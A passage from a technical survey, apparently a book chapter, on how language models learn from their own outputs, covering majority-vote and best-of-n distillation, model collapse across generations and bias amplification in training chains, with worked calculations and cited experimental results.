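| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| Science (ARC) | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Science (OpenBookQA) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Sentence inference (ANLI-A2) | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| Sentence inference (ANLI-A3) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

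The trained model's single answers beat the original model's single answers on all six tests and the original's majority vote on three. A model that copied the votes perfectly could not have beaten them on the training questions, so the trained model must have generalized from its training data. Wrong majorities tended to be small and so contributed fewer traces, which probably helped.

Smaller students also learned from the same traces. A 62-billion-parameter model improved from 29.7% to 57.4% on school mathematics, just above the 56.5% that the large model originally scored with single answers. The smaller model did not exceed the large model's score from voting over several answers.

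*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating the majority vote as the model learns. The model answers each question 64 times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match the current majority. Training uses the test questions themselves, without their correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate science questions. After training, its single answers were also considerably more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Updating the vote makes this possible, because what the model learns on one question can correct the majority answer on another.

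The gains on AIME are surprising because the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were nevertheless correct. Most of the model's answers were wrong in different ways, so they did not match the majority and correctly earned nothing. But when the majority is wrong, only wrong answers earn rewards, so the improvement probably came from the problems on which the vote was right.

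Some of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072 tokens. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right, probably because the model had learned to stop and state its answer. It gained only 17 points on the hardest level. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the gain in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, which already reasoned well and rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

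Later work confirms the danger in the voting example. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so gains a larger share of the next vote. It uses an external tool to check the answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem for signs that the correct answer is disappearing. Voting also works on fewer tasks than other filters. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that voting requires answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

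### Keeping the best of many answers

If a scoring model is available, the slow teacher can write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, and a student can learn to produce such answers in one attempt. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit on how far this moves the model:

KL(best-of-n, original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

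The right-hand side is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the square root of this quantity in their formula for the effects of selecting too hard.

The expression follows from a short calculation. Rank the possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, and assume that there are no ties. An answer at rank u wins only if the other n − 1 answers rank lower, so selection multiplies its probability by

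n × u^(n − 1)

a factor that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times their average log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the expression above.

The model changes less when answers tie in score. If half of its answers are right and the score only separates right from wrong, the best of 64 is almost always right, but the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, compared with the bound of 3.17. A small change to the model can therefore bring a large gain in accuracy. The calculation also shows that no answer can become more than n times as probable as before.

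In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Google's Gemma models. Their loss combines both directions of the KL divergence, one of which favors covering all the good answers while the other favors concentrating on a few. They also train in rounds, updating the reference model to follow the student. Rounds save computation because the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four, so six perfect rounds of best-of-two would equal best-of-64. On several benchmarks, the resulting models beat those trained with other methods of learning from human preferences.

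### Removing the intermediate steps

Students trained on voted answers still write out their reasoning and only skip the repeated attempts. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the reasoning as well. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write intermediate text before answering questions. They kept the answers that stayed consistent across repeated or reordered attempts, deleted the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to give the answers directly.

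| Task | Slow method | Quick answer | Slow answer | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | Rewrite the question without the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging chatbot answers (agreement with people) | Score several criteria separately | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
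| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reason step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student beat the slow method on three of the five tasks. In judging, it used four tokens per decision, compared with about 2,100 for the slow method. But the student had been trained on each task, while the original model had not. On the last-letter task, training on the model's own quick answers with the same consistency check raised the score from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the student's gain was possible without slow reasoning. A student trained on the slow method's answers without the check scored 87.5%.

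The mathematics student learned nothing useful from 7,461 examples. Errors in the data can explain only part of this, since 57% of the training answers were right. The more likely cause is that each step depends on the result of the previous one. A model that writes out its steps can read each result back, while a model that answers immediately must do the whole calculation inside its layers. Yu and colleagues note that deleting steps gradually works much better than deleting them all at once, though it still does not match written reasoning.

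PaLM's results fit this explanation. Self-training on both traces and direct answers raised its score on school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 32.2% when it had to answer without writing any steps. The same trained model scored 73.5% when it wrote out steps.

In chess, a single pass can still capture much of the benefit of search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. The network never looks ahead at possible moves, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes as grandmaster level. Stockfish remained stronger, so the network approximated its search very well but did not fully replace it.

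There are theoretical reasons to expect such a limit. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that one pass through a network cannot always reproduce a long chain of dependent steps. Voting and best-of-n do not face this limit in the same way, because their samples are independent and the student can still reason at length in its single answer.

### Learning from extra context

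Self-distillation can also give the teacher context that the student does not see. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) describes a setup in which the teacher is a copy of the student that reads a verified solution before predicting each token of the student's answer. The student is unlikely to outperform a teacher that has the solution, so the relevant comparison is with the same model before training.

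The kind of context the copy is given strongly affects how its predictions change. In the earlier problem of counting the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or by 5, suppose the student adds 33 and 20 and answers 53. A critique that points out the double counting should change the copy's predictions mainly where the student ought to have subtracted 6. A reference solution might instead count the 53 numbers divisible by neither and subtract them from 100. That solution would change the predictions from the first line, even though the student had started correctly.

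In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), students trained with critiques matched to their own steps scored 5.27 points higher than those trained with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than those trained by reinforcement learning. A separate, fixed model wrote the critiques.

Giving the teacher more information can help or harm the student. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model learned more when its teacher copy saw the full solution than when it saw only the final answer. But *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports that full solutions can harm models that already reason at length. According to the same review, feedback from running the student's programs helps, and in another experiment step-by-step hints led to a score of 71.3, compared with 63.0 without extra context.

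Verified solutions and test results give the model outside knowledge, so these gains do not show that a model can improve unaided. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sets up a comparison that can distinguish unaided improvement from gains that depend on outside knowledge. It supplies three kinds of context from three sources, one of which uses only the model's own majority answers. Those answers are subject to the same errors as any other majority vote.

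### What a model can gain from its own judgement

Without outside help, extra computation can only make knowledge already in the model easier to use. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening. It trains a model to put most of its probability on the answers it rates highest. The rating can be a vote, a written judgement or, in their theory, the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

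Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing token by token leads to A and misses the 36% answer. Drawing many samples and keeping the most probable one finds it, and training on the result can raise its probability. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that once this probability exceeds one half, choosing token by token also finds the answer.

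The cost depends on coverage, the average over questions of

1 / (probability of the highest-rated answer)

If that probability is 1/2 on half the questions and 1/100 on the other half, the average of its inverse is 51, and the harder half accounts for almost all of it. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this average. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can need far fewer samples for some types of model.

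Huang, Block and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 answers. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by a relative 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. The baseline was the original model choosing the most probable token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Probability can also be a poor guide to quality. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, choosing the most probable answer from more samples favored short answers that skipped the reasoning, and accuracy could fall.

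Sharpening therefore works only if a model's ratings are better than its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this directly:

gap = accuracy of the answers a model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, 52% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between the accuracy of the accepted answers and that of all its answers is then 12 points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however many it rejects.

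The researchers drew 128 answers per question from models of many sizes. On mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap. With the more reliable checking methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen2 model, including one with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly, since a model that does not know a fact has no way to check it. Solutions to small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models checked them well enough to benefit. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the answers it accepted were right.

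### Whether repeated rounds keep helping

Song and colleagues also trained models on their own accepted answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format.

The models' answers also became less diverse. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to recognise rare correct answers and settle on wrong ones, as in the harder half of the voting example. Huang, Gu and colleagues saw a milder sign of this loss of diversity. After training, voting with PaLM worked best at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, which they attribute to less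 varied output. The voted answers still improved, so accuracy can rise despite some loss of variety.

New information can make more rounds of distillation useful. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates reinforcement learning with self-distillation, so each round of distillation has new experience to learn from. Games provide even more reliable information, because the search applies the exact rules and every finished game has a definite result. AlphaGo Zero kept improving this way through weeks of self-play. A language model that grades its own mathematics has no comparable source of correction, so a developer who wants more than a few useful rounds will probably need to add a tool, a checker or new data.

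## Errors over successive generations of models

Each student in a distillation chain inherits its teacher's errors and adds some of its own. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse and trace it to three sources:

- **Finite sampling.** The student sees a limited number of outputs, so some of the teacher's rarer ones are missing by chance.
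- **Limited capacity.** The student may be unable to represent the teacher's distribution, as when a single bell curve has to stand in for two separate peaks.
- **Imperfect training.** The learning procedure may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

Finite sampling is regarded as the main source of error. More data reduces it but does not remove the other two sources. Limited model capacity on its own introduces error only once. For example, if the first model can only fit a bell curve to the data, a second model of the same kind can copy that curve exactly.

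### Copying a normal distribution

The simplest chain has only sampling error. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first model is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of 100 samples from the real data. The second is fitted in the same way to 100 samples from the first, and so on.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small by a factor of 99/100 on average. The expected variance after k generations is therefore

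0.99^k

which is 0.90 after 10 generations and 0.37 after 100.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance of almost every individual chain still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage rises and falls leave a net loss. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays at 1 because a few chains have very large variances. After 100 generations, the median chain has about 36% of its original variance with the correction and 13% without it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a chain with a million samples per generation would last about 10,000 times as long as one with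 100.

The mean also drifts. With the corrected estimate, its expected squared distance from the true value is k/100 after k generations, which grows without limit. Increasing the sample size each generation can limit the drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives the example of a sample that doubles every generation. The expected squared distance is then 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/400 + …, which stays below 2/100 however long the chain is.

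### Why rare cases disappear first

Now suppose that the models copy word frequencies. A word that appears once in the training data has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in an equally large sample from the first model. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. The frequencies of common words fluctuate too, but they have much further to fall. A formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the chance that a word has vanished:

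| Appearances in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A real language model gives some probability even to words it has never seen, so words would disappear less abruptly. The same reasoning applies to rare facts and unusual ways of writing. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often concern marginalized groups.

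Low-temperature sampling causes much faster losses. For a normal distribution, sampling at temperature T multiplies the variance by T in every generation. At a temperature of 0.8, 33% of the variance remains after five generations, no matter how many samples each model is trained on. Low temperature can help a single student surpass its teacher by removing scattered errors, but over a chain it also removes rare correct answers.

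### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated 64 tokens to follow each 64-token block of the training text. The next generation trained on this generated dataset, which was as large as the original. The researchers continued to the ninth generation and repeated the experiment five times.

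Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Even the worst of these models predicted the articles far better than the original OPT-125M did, so they had still learned something about the task. The experiment also used beam search to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably reduced the variety of the text faster than finite sampling alone would have.

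Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image models from scratch on 70,000 photographs of faces and on 60,000 handwritten digits. They compared three kinds of training data for the later generations:

- With generated images alone, both quality and variety fell within five generations. By the tenth, the digits were illegible.
- With generated images and the original real ones, quality and variety still fell, but more slowly.
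- With generated images and enough fresh real ones in every generation, the decline stopped. The models settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first one had been.

Sampling closer to the most typical images preserved quality but made variety fall faster. In simulations with fresh real data, a modest number of generated samples could improve the models, but too many made them worse. The generated samples could help because they carried information from the real samples used to train earlier models.

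### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each new generated dataset replaced the one before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulates instead, and they compare the two cases in linear regression. Let d be the number of input dimensions, T the number of examples added per generation and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. A model trained on the real data alone has an expected error of

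σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

If each model trains only on labels from the model before it, the error of the nth model is n times this amount. If each model trains on all the data so far, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The noise from the ith dataset has less effect because that dataset is only one of i when it first enters training. Its influence on the fit shrinks to 1/i, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i².

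Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers considered a third case, in which each model trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but generated entirely by the previous model. The table gives the multiplier for each case.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing dataset | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
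| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A growing dataset slows the decline considerably, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it.

They then trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The figures are cross-entropies on held-out stories, so lower is better.

| | 1st generation | 4th, data kept | 4th, data replaced | 10th, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
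| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | |

For the first model, training on a growing dataset of generated stories gave 2.18 in the fourth generation, between the results for keeping and replacing the data. The second row shows how much low temperature worsens the results when later models aren't trained on the original data.

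The models that kept the old data improved slightly, but they also trained on more text and for more steps, so the improvement does not show that they learned anything new from the generated stories. OpenAI's models had written the "real" stories, so every model in the experiment was already a student of a stronger teacher, and keeping the data meant training on that teacher's outputs again in every generation.

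A limit on average error does not guarantee that rare cases are preserved. In the same paper's experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when old images were kept, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated images.

### The cost of a small generated share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. In the simplest version of their theory, the error of a linear model trained on n examples is approximately

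σ² × d / n + p² × c²

where p is the generated share of the data and c² measures how far the rule behind the generated labels is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose the true value is 10, the generated labels average 12, and they make up 10% of the data. The model's estimate settles at 10.2, for a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.1² × 4. Collecting more of the same mixture only makes the model more certain of 10.2.

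The paper's best-known claim is that generated data can cause collapse even when it makes up only 1% of the total. This is correct if collapse means, as the paper defines it, that larger datasets stop helping. But the lasting error can be tiny. With 100 dimensions and with σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1% share adds an error of 0.0001, and the ordinary error is larger than that until the dataset reaches a million examples. A 10% share adds an error of 0.01, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 10,000 examples.

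The theory's definition of synthetic data includes any data from the wrong distribution, so systematic human mistakes would have the same effect. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same lasting error when the model learns by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models by training GPT-2 on simple stories. When the training data included generated stories, the model improved more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show that it would. When trained only on generated stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with less than 10 billion tokens of data and worse with more than 30 billion.

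The two theories are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays below a limit if old data remains in the training set, while Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a fixed share of flawed data prevents the error from falling to zero. Much of the dispute is about which of these outcomes should be called *collapse*.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers in *Position*. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only an error that grows forever. Other definitions concern a loss of variety or of rare cases, the appearance of invented data, or a smaller benefit from more data. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments with faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence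 that keeping old data prevents collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues also use "collapse" in several senses. They prove that, for normal distributions, the models move arbitrarily far from the original data on average, but their definition of collapse emphasizes the loss of rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks.

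Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, and colleagues conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely but that models will lose some rare cases. They calculate that, in a simple model of copied frequencies, trillions of generations could pass before only one outcome remained, though rare words disappear far sooner.

### Filtering in every generation

Filtering the training data can counteract the errors each generation adds. According to *Spend Wisely* (2025), Feng and colleagues (2024), among others, derived conditions under which checking the data prevents collapse in a single round. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes a related result for classification, in which the rates at which an imperfect checker accepts right and wrong labels determine whether training can recover the best possible classifier.

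A simple model shows why these rates matter over a whole chain. Suppose each student copies its training answers but gets 5% of the right ones wrong. Without a filter, accuracy falls from 100% to 36% in 20 generations and eventually to zero. Now let a filter accept right answers r times as often as wrong ones. Accuracy then settles at

(0.95 × r − 1) / (r − 1)

if r is greater than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Otherwise it still falls to zero.

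| How much more often the filter accepts right answers (r) | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 0% |
| 1.1 times | 45% |
| 2 times | 90% |
| 9.5 times | 94% |

The last row uses the earlier checker, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An imperfect filter can therefore stop the decline if it removes errors faster than copying adds them. Even a weak filter is enough if copying is accurate, and the starting accuracy does not affect the final accuracy unless the starting accuracy is zero.

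The calculation assumes that the filter treats all wrong answers alike. A filter might instead accept right answers 50% of the time and one popular misconception 60% of the time. If 10% of the answers initially contain the misconception and the rest are right, this filter raises the misconception's share to 41% after 10 generations and 81% after 20, even if each student copies the filtered answers perfectly.

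Training repeatedly with a biased filter can reduce a model's error at first and then increase it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated training in linear regression with a filter whose knowledge may be wrong. Whether filtering helps in the short term depends on the filter's bias, how selective it is and how many samples the model generates. For illustration, suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, and each round moves it halfway towards the filter's preferred value of 10.5. The model goes to 9.25, 9.88, 10.19 and 10.34, so its error shrinks for two rounds and then grows. After four rounds it is closer to the true value than when it started, but further away than it was after the second round.

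*Spend Wisely* found a similar rise and fall in performance in experiments that used a reward to filter a model's own data and kept the amount of filtered data fixed each round. When the amount grew, performance usually kept improving, although some models still declined after very extensive fine-tuning. A biased reward or the loss of variety that comes with repeated self-training could cause this pattern.

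### One fixed teacher or a chain of teachers

The regression result also shows that error accumulates when each student becomes the next teacher, but not when every student learns from the same teacher. If a model trained on real data has an error of 1 unit, each student trained on its noisy labels has an expected error of 2, no matter how many students it teaches. In a chain that starts with that model, the tenth model has an expected error of 10.

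Soft labels can remove much of this difference. If the teacher in the regression example supplies its exact predictions instead of noisy labels, a student with enough inputs copies it perfectly, and the error stays at 1 along the whole chain. In a language model, soft labels include the probability of a rare word even if that word never appears in the sampled text. Limited capacity and imperfect training still cause errors, and repeated self-distillation can eventually cause underfitting. If models write the passages that the teacher labels, rare subjects can still disappear from those passages.

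For pure copying, a fixed strong teacher is safer than a chain. A chain makes sense when each step adds more than it loses. In *LoOPSD* (2026), the teacher is a version of the student that runs some of its layers more than once, so the student has extra computation to learn from in every round of distillation. On a set of logic problems, the student's later layers improved more after three rounds than after one. This is evidence that a few rounds can build on each other, but three rounds are too few to reveal damage that accumulates slowly.

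Developers already use students as teachers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 as sources of training data. The researchers chose R1's student because it solved 91.9% of the training problems with four attempts per problem, while QwQ-32B solved 79.3%. They then sampled more answers and kept only those that matched the answer key, which gave them solutions to 1,363 of 1,373 problems and removed much of the risk of inherited errors. The comparison does not show how much the new students lost by learning from R1's student instead of R1 itself.

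Studies of longer chains of language models are less common, and not all of them measure ability. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of ten 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 students, each on the outputs of the one before, and tracked one inherited trait. The trait's strength, measured inside the network, fell by only about 7% with each doubling of the chain's length. Knowledge may fade at a different rate, since a trait can affect many answers while a rare fact affects very few. Each student also started from the same base model, so it began with the original pretrained knowledge.

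### How laboratory chains differ from real training

When every generation is trained from the same base model, errors can pass between generations only through the data. *SIGMA* (2026) contrasts this design with one in which each generation also inherits the previous model's parameters, which it describes as closer to real practice. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, at least for pretraining, because they knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's parameters. Repeated fine-tuning of one model does carry parameters forward, so which design is more realistic depends on the stage of training.

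The early experiments differ from real model development in ways that make their results too pessimistic. Developers keep their old data after each model, and their datasets have grown. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. New models are also usually trained better than old ones, so the quality of generated text can rise from one generation to the next, whereas most laboratory chains use the same small model throughout. Developers also filter their data.

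Other features make the experiments' results too optimistic. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that people usually select the best-looking generated data before using it, and that this selection speeds up the loss of variety. Most chains also involve only one model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considers models that learn from one another's outputs, which could spread both knowledge that some of them lack and their errors.

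It is also unclear how much human-written data a long chain needs. Keeping 10% was enough to make the damage minor over nine generations of OPT-125M. But *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop the decline, and treats the amount required as an open question.

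## Biases and hidden traits passed from model to model

A chain of models can keep its average score while the content of its answers drifts. A student that scores 90% on one skill and 30% on another has the same average as a teacher that scores 80% and 40%. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that strong skills improved and weak ones got worse when they repeatedly trained models on generated examples. An average is even less likely to reveal a change in political slant or in how readily a model gives dangerous advice.

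### How a majority grows

Bias amplification means that a model's outputs are more biased than the data it learned from. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when such outputs become training data for the next model. Suppose 60% of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and 40% are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. If a model reproduces these frequencies, it labels 60% of new pictures "nurse", and the next training set has the same split. If it always picks the most probable label instead, it labels everyone a nurse. This raises its accuracy from 52% to 60%, but a student trained on its labels gets no examples labeled "doctor".

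Intermediate temperatures produce the same result more slowly. The table shows the majority's share if each student copies its data exactly and then generates the next training set at the stated temperature.

| Temperature | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

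Low temperature favors the teacher's majority answer, which lets a student surpass a teacher whose errors are scattered. But if the majority answer is a stereotype or a shared misconception, low temperature removes the answers that differ from it.

New human data limits the damage. If people add m examples in each round and the model adds k, Taori and Hashimoto prove that

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

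where δ is the most bias that one round of training can add. With δ at 2 percentage points and 80% of the new examples coming from the model, the bias can never grow by more than 10 points. The proof assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

In one experiment, half the pictures showed dogs and the model supplied 80% of the new labels. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points, and its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points. The classifier always gave its most probable label, but networks that fit their training data very closely tend to reproduce the frequencies of the labels in that data where they are uncertain, so they behave much like models that pick labels at random according to their probabilities.

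Gender labels were less stable. In photographs of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women, and the model after 16 rounds labelled 97%. Most of the bias therefore came from one round of ordinary training, before any feedback. With GPT-2, the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a form of random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

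### Political slant and gender gaps

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tracked political slant through ten generations of GPT-2 trained on model-written news. The experiment started with 1,518 real articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier rated 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the real articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation trained on model-written ones. The models generated text deterministically, the condition under which Taori and Hashimoto's account predicts the most amplification.

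Mixing in a random 10% of the real articles in every generation reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth generation. In a second experiment, which used only centrist articles as its real data, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% with the same mixing. The models were moving closer to their human-written data, so the rise doesn't show that the mixing failed. Without mixing, the text was also largely incoherent by the tenth generation, which makes the classifier's later ratings hard to interpret.

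Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters for four rounds on its own continuations of professional biographies. Its accuracy at identifying people's occupations rose from 80.1% to 81.9%, while an index of the accuracy gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 20.4. The researchers conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. In the first round, which supports this, the index rose to 15.8 while the score on the exam benchmark MMLU barely changed. By the fourth round, however, the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1% to 33.8%, where guessing gives 25%. When the model instead wrote new biographies from a few examples, the index rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5.

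### Iterated learning

A chain can also drift because of the biases its models start with. Iterated learning is a theory from cognitive science about how languages and beliefs change when each generation learns from the last. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Each model combines its prior (its initial bias) with examples from its predecessor, selects the most probable explanation, and then generates examples for the next model.

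Suppose every learner starts out 60% confident that it should write formally and 40% confident that it should write casually. Writers of either kind produce examples in their own style 70% of the time. Each learner sees two examples from the previous generation. If the examples are split, it falls back on its prior and becomes formal, so it becomes casual only if both are casual. A formal generation then has a casual successor 9% of the time, while a casual generation has a formal successor 51% of the time. In the long run, 85% of generations are formal, even though each learner started out only 60% confident in formality. Ren and colleagues prove a stronger result for idealised learners, whose confidence eventually concentrates on a single explanation.

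More data per generation weakens the prior's influence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which extends the theory to fine-tuning, describes 50,000 passages per generation as enough to slow the amplification but not eliminate it.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory by having models such as GPT-4 pass examples along through prompts, with no change to their parameters. The task was to work out which of five objects switched on a light. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. When the evidence was weak, five of six versions of the prompt led the chain to near certainty that the screen did not affect the light, although the examples never established this. Filtering the examples could redirect this drift. In a chain that invented acronyms, about 94% ended up as common words in one setting, compared with 25%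 when the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words.

The broadest recent test found that models rarely amplify the traits they inherit. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misanthropy, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. Most traits persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 chains trained on documents showed a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth cycle onwards. When a trait did grow, the model usually became less coherent, and one superstitiously optimistic model eventually wrote little except emojis.

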